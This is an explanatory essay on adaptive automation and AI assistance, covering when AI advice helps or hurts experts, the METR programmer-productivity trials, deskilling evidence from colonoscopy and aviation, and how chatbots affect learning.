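As a compromise, the software could watch for signs of trouble and suggest a change, which the person can refuse. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, a master's thesis from North Carolina State University, Clamann (2003) tested this with 40 novices on a simulated air traffic control task. When their scores on a second task showed overload, the computer either suggested a change in automation or imposed it. People did better during automated periods if the computer had suggested the change, and there was no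 sign that this depended on the kind of help. Clamann had expected that having to answer suggestions would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions. The result may overstate the benefit of suggestions, though, because people could accept help when it suited them.

How the software asks may also matter. In an experiment with 60 people on the same process-plant simulation, some could choose a level of automation freely, some were prompted to choose and some had to choose. All three approaches reduced the harm from noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Forcing a choice had a slight advantage over the other two.

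But people stop paying attention to software that asks too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of its proposed plans. In August 2026 the company began replacing the requests with an automated check as the default on most subscription plans, though users can still switch back. A choice between approaches seems to hold people's attention better than a request to approve one more command. Anthropic found that offering such a choice was also the agent's most common reason for stopping on its own, accounting for 35% of those stops.

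Even a good proposal is useless to someone too busy to read it. The user could instead set the level of help beforehand, like the owner who programs a household robot. The experienced air traffic controller from the earlier example, who can follow 12 aircraft, might tell the system at the start of a shift to take over any beyond that, and so avoid having to answer a question at the busiest moment. The setting would be wrong late in the night, when the controller can follow only 9, unless the controller remembered to adjust it or the system suggested a change.

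## Do skilled people perform worse with AI help?

Some studies have found that skilled people do worse with AI help. Most of the research compares how well people read medical images, answer customers' questions or write software with and without AI. If help never made skilled people's work worse, the only reason to withdraw it from them would be to protect their ability to work alone. Simple arithmetic shows how help can make their work worse even when the AI is usually right.

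### How good advice can lower accuracy

Suppose that someone answers a series of yes-or-no questions and sees an AI's proposed answer to each one. Four quantities decide whether the advice helps:

- *a* is the share of questions the person would get right alone.
- *m* is the share the AI gets right.
- *r* is the chance that the person, when wrong, adopts correct advice.
- *w* is the chance that the person, when right, adopts wrong advice.

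Advice corrects an error when the person is wrong, the AI is right and the person switches. It introduces an error when the person is right, the AI is wrong and the person switches. If the two make their errors independently, so that the AI does no worse on the questions the person gets wrong, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *m* × *r* − *a* × (1 − *m*) × *w*

The table applies this to three invented people who get advice from an AI that is right 85% of the time.

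| Per 100 questions | *a* | *r* | *w* | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 27.2 | 4.5 | +22.7 |
| Expert who can't tell good advice from bad | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 | −4.0 |
| Expert who usually can | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | +2.0 |

The novice judges advice poorly and adopts half of the AI's wrong answers, but still gains a lot because there are 40 errors to correct. The expert makes only 5 errors, so even an expert who always knew when to believe the AI would gain just 4.25 points, compared with 34 for a novice with the same ability. Wrong advice could also lead the expert to change any of their 95 correct answers.

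Someone who can't tell good advice from bad is as likely to adopt one as the other, so *r* equals *w* and the formula simplifies to *r* × (*m* − *a*). Advice then helps them if the AI is more accurate than they are and harms them if it is less accurate. To break even, an expert who is right 95% of the time needs to be about 3.4 times as likely to adopt correct advice when they are wrong as to adopt wrong advice when they are right. The novice in the table would gain even if they were three times as likely to adopt wrong advice as correct advice.

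The expert's loss therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were right 97% of the time, the expert who can't tell good advice from bad would gain 0.8 points instead of losing 4.0. AI has improved a great deal since most of the studies below were done, so their results for experts may well be out of date even where the reasoning still holds.

In practice, errors are rarely independent, because a case that is hard for a person is often hard for a machine too. Suppose the AI is still right 85% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time on the questions the expert gets wrong. The expert who can usually tell good advice from bad now corrects 1.2 errors per 100 questions and introduces 1.15, so the gain of 2.0 points almost disappears. How much an AI helps an expert therefore depends mainly on its accuracy on the cases the expert gets wrong, rather than on its overall accuracy.

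The formula also leaves out time, and it assumes that people think as hard with an AI beside them as they do alone.

### Older mammography software

Researchers at City University London reanalysed a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that it seemed to harm the most skilled readers' performance the most (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*). Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians each read 180 women's films twice, once with the marks and once without. Sixty of the women had cancer. The researchers who ran the trial had found no significant difference overall, and no evidence that the software affected able and less able readers differently.

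Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that gains and losses were cancelling out. They scored each reader's skill as the share of cancers the reader flagged for further tests without the software, minus the share of healthy women the reader flagged. A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfection, and the readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The researchers scored each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software. They then estimated how the chance of catching a cancer depended on both scores, with and without the software's marks.

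With the marks, the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate on the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most skilled readers' rate on the 15 hardest cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). That is less than one extra cancer caught per reader in the first group and about two more missed per reader in the second.

The likely reason is that the software failed on the same cancers as the readers. It marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 hard ones. The six best readers had caught 40% of the hard cancers without the software, so they did better than it on those cases. A reader who trusts the software may also take an unmarked area as a sign that nothing is there, so a missing mark can act as wrong advice.

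There is good reason to doubt the size of the loss. The researchers chose the cutoff between the two groups after seeing where the software's effect changed from help to harm, which tends to exaggerate the difference. With six readers and 15 cancers, there were only about 90 readings, and the loss amounts to about 13 decisions.

Luck is another problem, because the researchers picked the best readers using the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. Some of the six were probably lucky on the first reading and would have done worse on the second with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues think luck had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they caught. But the relationship only narrowly missed significance, so this is weak evidence. The other 44 readers caught 29% of the hard cancers alone. If the six had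 owed their whole lead over that group to luck, they would have lost 11 points on a second reading anyway. That is an extreme assumption, but the software's real effect was probably smaller than 14.5 points.

Another study found evidence that the software could mislead people, though not that it misled the best readers most. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers use the same computer-aided detection (CAD) software on 60 cases. These included 30 cancers, 20 of which the researchers chose because the software failed to mark them. The readers caught only 52% of the cancers.

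The researchers then gave the same films to 19 other readers without the software. This group caught significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for the cancers the software had failed to mark. The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second study only after the first had surprised them. The software also failed far more often on these films than it would in a clinic.

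In both the original trial and these studies, readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. The Royal College of Radiologists now wants trainees to follow a similar order. But the readers did not have to commit to an answer first, so a reader in a hurry could go straight to the marks.

### Newer AI and readers of different experience

More recent studies of medical imaging mostly find that experienced readers gain from AI, but less than beginners do. In the Singapore study described at the start, the share of cancers that the four consultants caught rose only 2 percentage points with AI. With so few consultants, Goh and colleagues could not rule out a loss of 1.9 points or a gain of 6.4, which is more than the junior residents gained.

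With AI, junior residents classified 78.9% of the 500 women correctly, up from 75.8%. Senior residents rose from 76.1% to 80.4% and consultants from 82.3% to 83.9%, though the consultants' gain could again be due to chance. No group raised more false alarms with AI. But no group improved significantly on the study's main measure, which scores how well readers rank cancers above healthy scans.

The consultants improved only slightly with AI, even though they missed almost a third of the cancers without it. The AI may have missed the same cancers, or it may have marked them and the consultants, who had never used such a tool, dismissed the marks. The averages don't show which happened. The hospital would need better software in the first case, and the consultants would need practice with the tool in the second.

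Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which readers looked for cancer on chest X-rays, CT scans or MRI scans, with and without AI. Thirteen gave enough detail to separate readers by experience.

| Readers' experience | Cancers caught alone | Cancers caught with AI | Healthy cases cleared alone | Healthy cases cleared with AI |
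|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 77% | 85% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 to 9 years | 63% | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| Under 5 years | 62% | 77% | 88% | 91% |

With AI help, the most experienced readers gained 8 points in cancers caught, and the least experienced gained 15. But the most experienced readers missed fewer cancers to start with, and AI removed about 35% of their misses, close to the 39% it removed for beginners. The formula predicts similar proportions if the AI is about as accurate on everyone's misses and people at every level accept correct advice about equally often. The experts' smaller gain therefore doesn't show that they used the AI badly.

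These averages come from few people, and many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies. In most of the studies, readers saw the same images twice, so memory may have helped the second time. Some individuals can also do worse even when the average does not. A study of 140 radiologists found that experience was a poor predictor of who would benefit from AI.

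An experienced professional can easily become a beginner when a task falls outside their specialty. In one of the reviewed studies, two general radiologists judged whether tumours of the nose and sinuses had spread towards the eye, a task normally done by head and neck specialists. They correctly ruled out spread in only 48% of the cases without it when working alone, and in 96% with AI. A rule that withdrew help based on job title or years of experience might have withdrawn it from them.

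*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviewed studies published since 2021 and similarly found that the least experienced readers of scans generally gained the most from AI. Experts gained less in accuracy, but AI helped them find subtle injuries and read scans more consistently, and in some studies they worked faster.

The review also found that the AI's accuracy depended heavily on the body part. It was good at hips, but in representative studies it missed more neck and spine fractures than senior radiologists did. In the formula's terms, *m* is lower than *a* for a senior radiologist looking at a neck, so following the advice is risky unless the radiologist is good at rejecting it. Glinkowski and colleagues recommend using AI selectively, according to the body part and its risks, and under supervision. This makes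 more sense for senior radiologists than switching AI off altogether, since they may do better with AI on hips but worse with it on necks.

### When the advice is wrong

Even if AI helps experts on average, wrong advice can make them perform much worse on particular cases. In 2023, researchers in Germany and the Netherlands published an experiment that measured this effect in radiologists at three levels of experience. According to the trade publication Inside Precision Medicine, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale that doctors use to decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they also saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

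Radiologists' experience made a large difference only when the suggested rating was wrong. In those cases, the least experienced chose the right rating less than 20% of the time and the most experienced 45.5% of the time. When the suggested rating was correct, the least experienced chose it almost 80% of the time and the most experienced 82% of the time.

Experts are better than beginners at rejecting wrong advice, as supporters of keeping AI help on for experts argue, but they are still not very good at it. When the AI's rating was wrong, radiologists who averaged more than 15 years' experience failed to give the right one more than half of the time. Thomas Dratsch, who led the study, said the researchers had expected wrong advice to influence the less experienced radiologists and were surprised that it also hurt the experts.

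The figures compare the radiologists' accuracy with good and bad advice, but not without advice, so they do not show that the radiologists would have done better alone. The advice was also wrong 30% of the time, which is a very high rate. If only 5% of the ratings had been wrong, a drop of about 37 points on those cases would have lowered the experienced group's overall accuracy by less than 2 points, which a good AI could easily make up for on other cases. But people who rarely see the AI make a mistake may become less likely to notice one.

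### Customer support

In office work, speed matters as well as accuracy, and AI can improve one while harming the other. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Some agents got the assistant earlier than others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet have it.

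Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. The less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and did better work. The most experienced and most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Which of these effects matters more for the best agents depends on what the company wants. Suppose a top agent handles 100 chats a day without AI and solves 90 of the customers' problems, but with AI handles 103 chats and solves only 88% of the problems. Solved problems rise from 90 to about 91 a day, while unsolved ones rise from 10 to about 12. A manager who counts solved problems would keep the assistant on, and one who worries about losing customers might let the best agents turn it off.

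The agents' results fit educational psychologists' account of redundant help. A suggested reply teaches a new agent something, but a top agent could probably have written something as good. The suggestion saves the top agent typing, but it also makes it tempting to accept a slightly worse answer. The study was not an experiment on attention, so this is only a plausible explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) note that other studies of generative AI at work had also tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers, and that there had been less research on highly skilled people, a gap they set out to fill.

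### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. Each programmer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, for a total of 246 tasks of about two hours each. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on a given task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

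Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting AI to save 39% of the time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

In screen recordings, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Reviewers found the finished work about equally good with or without AI, so the extra time did not obviously improve the code.

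Some of the evidence suggests that AI slowed the programmers down because they were experts. It slowed them more on the tasks they knew more about, and they said that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. But Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions from parts of the data, and they had no comparison group of less experienced programmers. The trial therefore shows that AI slowed these experts down, but it is weaker evidence that their expertise was the reason.

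Still, knowing a task well could turn a saving into a loss. Suppose that checking an AI's draft takes 20 minutes and that 56% of drafts are so bad that the programmer has to start again. A newcomer who needs an hour to do the task alone will average about 54 minutes with AI, saving 6. Someone who knows the code and needs only half an hour will average about 37 minutes with AI, losing 7. Real experts may check faster than newcomers, which would reduce the loss, but they may also reject more drafts.

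The programmers did not have to use AI on the tasks where the coin flip allowed it. They could have avoided most of the slowdown by ignoring the AI whenever it was likely to waste their time, but they believed it was helping. This is a problem for the idea that users should set their own level of help, because people who misjudge a tool's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points are unlikely to turn it off at the right moments. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, which didn't help, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

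### What happened when METR tried again

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they do not trust the results. The table shows the raw estimates from METR (2026), where a minus sign means that people finished faster with AI.

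| Trial | Change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later margins of error include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. The bigger problem is who took part and which tasks they chose. More programmers turned the study down because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone.

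A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has 10 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four, for an average saving of 34%. If the programmer submits only the first six to the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have added to the problem. Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR concludes that the true saving is probably larger than in the raw figures, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much larger.

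The second trial also suggests that programmers had some idea of where AI would help. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a time saving of 6% overall, but 12% on the tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. They made these predictions before the coin flip, so the results could not have influenced them. If the difference is real, the case for letting users choose is stronger than the first trial suggested, though 12% is still modest for tasks that people expected to go much faster.

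### Later evidence on skilled programmers

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models materially speed up developers, unlike the early 2025 models. METR has since used methods that don't require anyone to work without AI, though each has a weakness.

In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher used records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to estimate how much faster seven of METR's technical staff worked on the tasks where they used the agent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher treats this as an upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower, because people choose to use an agent on the tasks it does well and may also use it for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

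Surveys are easier to run than trials but depend on people's judgement of their own speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. They had been programming for 12 years on average. The median worker said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was asked.

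These figures may be unreliable. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, yet METR's first trial, which was running at the time, found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The respondents were different people, and value is not the same as speed, but the trial also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster. METR's own staff, who presumably knew this, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

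METR's newest result is a November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Since everyone used AI, we can't tell from the pilot whether they would have been slower or faster alone. But the difference between the two groups shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal, which is another reason not to apply a slowdown measured in early 2025 to the tools experts use now.

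Evidence from an AI company points in the same direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of research at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. These figures describe the whole company, so they cannot show how much any individual gained. But many of the people involved are highly skilled programmers, and the result would be surprising if AI were still slowing people like them down.

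Experienced programmers are therefore unlikely to be generally slower with the AI of late 2026. Some may still lose time on small changes to code they know very well, because AI can save them little time there and they have to read whatever it writes. A trial could test this by assigning such tasks to people with and without AI, but it would need experts willing to work without it. One programmer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

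## Does constant help wear away skill?

A programmer who would hate to go back to working without AI may still be able to. To learn whether constant help erodes people's skill, researchers have to take the help away and test them. They also need to know whether those people had the skill to begin with, because losing a skill is different from never acquiring it.

The two problems call for opposite schedules of help. If experts lose skill, designers can give beginners plenty of help but should make experts do some of their work alone, roughly as fading does. If beginners fail to acquire skill, the assistant should withhold answers at first and can offer them freely once the person can manage without them.

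### A fall in detection in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers in later years.

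The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, and the endoscopists then used it for some procedures but not others. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of patients examined without AI (145 of 648) and 25.3% of those examined with it (186 of 734).

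Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop from 28.4% to 22.4%. If each colonoscopy counts as independent, the confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not randomly choose which endoscopists would get AI. They compared one period of a few months with the next, so something else that changed over the winter could have caused the drop.

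The mix of patients, for example, strongly affects how often doctors find polyps. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Norwegian clinics found polyps of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients returning for checks after earlier polyps or cancer, and in 30% of patients with symptoms. On those figures, though, a change in mix would explain the drop among the Polish patients only if more than a fifth of them had shifted from the first group to the second, which would be a big change.

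The Polish result with AI is odd too. AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, yet these endoscopists found fewer adenomas with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps their skills had declined so much that AI couldn't make up for it. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the later rate without AI, 22.4%, was normal for those patients and AI added about 3 points. A comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI would have helped to settle this, because AI could not have caused any fall in their rate.

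If the loss is real, it also affects how to read the trials in which AI did well. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, points out that the endoscopists in those trials may already have been doing worse without AI because they were using it on other patients. In the Polish figures, endoscopists did 2.9 points better with AI than without it in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than they had before AI arrived.

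Lack of practice does not explain the drop well, since the endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the researchers think continuous exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Pedersen and colleagues mention another possible cause, citing an earlier finding that endoscopists' eyes travel less far across the screen when AI is on. Either would be a habit of looking less carefully, which might go away much faster than a lost skill would come back.

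### Longer studies in Japan and Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms and shared patients equally between the rooms. Matching similar patients from the two kinds of room left 4,712 cases, half with AI and half without.

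They tracked skill with a running score that rises when an endoscopist finds an adenoma in a patient and falls when they don't. In the simplest version, with a target of 25%, a patient with a detected adenoma adds 0.75 and a patient without one subtracts 0.25. The score stays level if the endoscopist finds adenomas in a quarter of patients and climbs if they find them in more.

Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. This is good news for skilled people, but the study had no group who never used AI. Endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, and that improvement could hide a small loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that some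 of the AI's developers were on the research team.

A letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), disputes what the detection figures mean. In the Japanese data, endoscopists working without AI found significantly more of the larger adenomas, and invasive cancer in more than twice as many patients. The letter attributes these differences to AI drawing endoscopists' attention away from dangerous growths and toward tiny ones that rarely matter.

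The two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. It's hard to believe that a distraction could make experienced endoscopists miss half of the invasive cancers, which are usually much easier to see than the growths AI is good at finding. A difference between the groups would also make the Japanese study less reassuring, since its conclusions depend on the groups being alike. But the letter's criticism of the measure is surely right, because an endoscopist gets the same credit for finding one 3 mm adenoma as for finding a large one.

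The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues is the most direct test so far, because the researchers took the AI away partway through. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

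| Share of patients in whom endoscopists found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI. When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six of the 13 individuals did worse, five did better and two stayed the same, which is about what chance would produce.

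Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some patients but not others, whereas the Norwegians stopped using it altogether, so the drop may be temporary and disappear once doctors give up AI completely. Mori is an author of both papers. A temporary effect would fit the suspicion that the Polish endoscopists had stopped looking as carefully, but there are other ways to reconcile the studies. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians even while they had it. The researchers suggest that some may have disliked it, and anyone who ignored it could hardly have come to depend on it.

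The trial was also too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced group, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced endoscopists did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one only 14. The trial excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed any loss of skill at finding the smallest ones, where AI helps most.

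Skills seem to fade when people stop using them entirely. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, looked at accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because several of the studies are randomised. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

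KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports on a study in which students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a restricted version that gave hints but not answers, or without AI. They all then took a test on the same topic without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems but scored 17% worse on the test. Those with the restricted version solved 127% more practice problems and scored about the same on the test.

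Suppose that students without AI solved 30 of every 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the test. Those with the ordinary chatbot would have solved about 44 and scored about 50, and those with the restricted tutor would have solved about 68 and scored 60. A teacher who judged the groups by their practice would have ranked the students without AI last, although neither of the other groups scored higher on the test.

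The restricted tutor therefore prevented the harm but taught the students no more than practice alone. This suggests that finished answers cause the damage and that hints are at least safe. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so a newer tutor might teach more.

The same can happen to professionals who are learning something new. Lenharo describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learnt, those with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work.

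*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. Participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions to answer alone. Participants could skip any question.

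| Results on the last three questions | Solved, after having AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after having AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with AI who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying its answers. As a result, 185 of the 191 people with AI stayed in, compared with only 120 of the 163 without it. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

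In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done equally well on the opening test. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than it used to. That is plausible, but the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short for adults to forget fractions, and the test came straight afterwards. Participants without AI had just spent that time practising, while those with it had just lost a tool they were using. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost nothing by giving up, whereas in most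 jobs they would. Nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over months.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what people do while help is available. In the experiment, 124 adults solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to AI, then alone again. Each request for help showed the correct position of one object and lowered the person's score by a fraction of a point.

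Afterwards, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked. This comparison isn't randomised. Of the 75 people who never asked, 42 had no AI to ask, but the other 33 chose not to use it and may have been better at the puzzles or more interested in them.

The researchers randomised the price of help. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if help slows learning, but the differences are too small to be confident about in a study of this size. All three groups improved, so at worst the AI slowed their learning.

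Wu, Belem and colleagues also built a statistical model of each person's underlying ability, based on speed and accuracy. In the model, ability at the end equals ability at the start plus a change, and the expected change is:

change = 0.668 − 0.531 × (ability at the start) + 0.125 × (share of time spent working alone)

Time alone is how long a participant thought about a puzzle before asking for help. Ability and time alone are both measured relative to the average participant, so 0.668 is the expected gain for someone average on both. The minus sign means that weaker participants improved more. Each extra minute alone, out of the 20, went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. When the researchers used the number of requests for help instead of time alone, it predicted nothing.

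So a person who asks often but thinks first may learn as much as one who seldom asks. This finding is tentative, because the margin of error on the 0.125 almost reaches zero and people chose how long to think, but it is worth testing in future designs. It agrees with what Liu and colleagues found about hints and with the results for Bastani and colleagues' restricted tutor.

AI may help beginners acquire a skill when they still have to do the work themselves. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six endoscopists, some of whom had trained with AI that marks growths. Those trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, though with only six people, individual talent could easily explain the result. But trainees using such a system still have to steer the camera, inspect the bowel and decide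 what each mark shows, so they get practice that a student who copies an answer does not.

### Practice without help

If experts lose skill because they stop using it, the obvious remedy is to work regularly without automated help. Everyone can do this, so nobody has to decide who counts as an expert. Airlines have the longest experience with this remedy, since autopilots and flight computers have done much of the flying for decades.

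Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. With the automation off, they still handled the controls and read the instruments reasonably well, although only two ever practised without any automation.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step or noticing that an instrument had failed. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude instructions, by an average of more than 4,600 feet. None of them practised this kind of navigation. In a 1971 study, pilots who stopped flying for four months likewise kept most of their hand skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and spot abnormal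 situations.

This is a bad sign for people who work with AI, which mostly takes over thinking. But Casner and colleagues also found that pilots' performance on the thinking tasks was related to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. Pilots who follow what the computer is doing may therefore keep their skills better than those who don't. The same could be true of programmers who read the AI's code carefully, though the attentive pilots may just have been better pilots to begin with.

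Hand skills can fade as well. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 airline pilots landed by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience.

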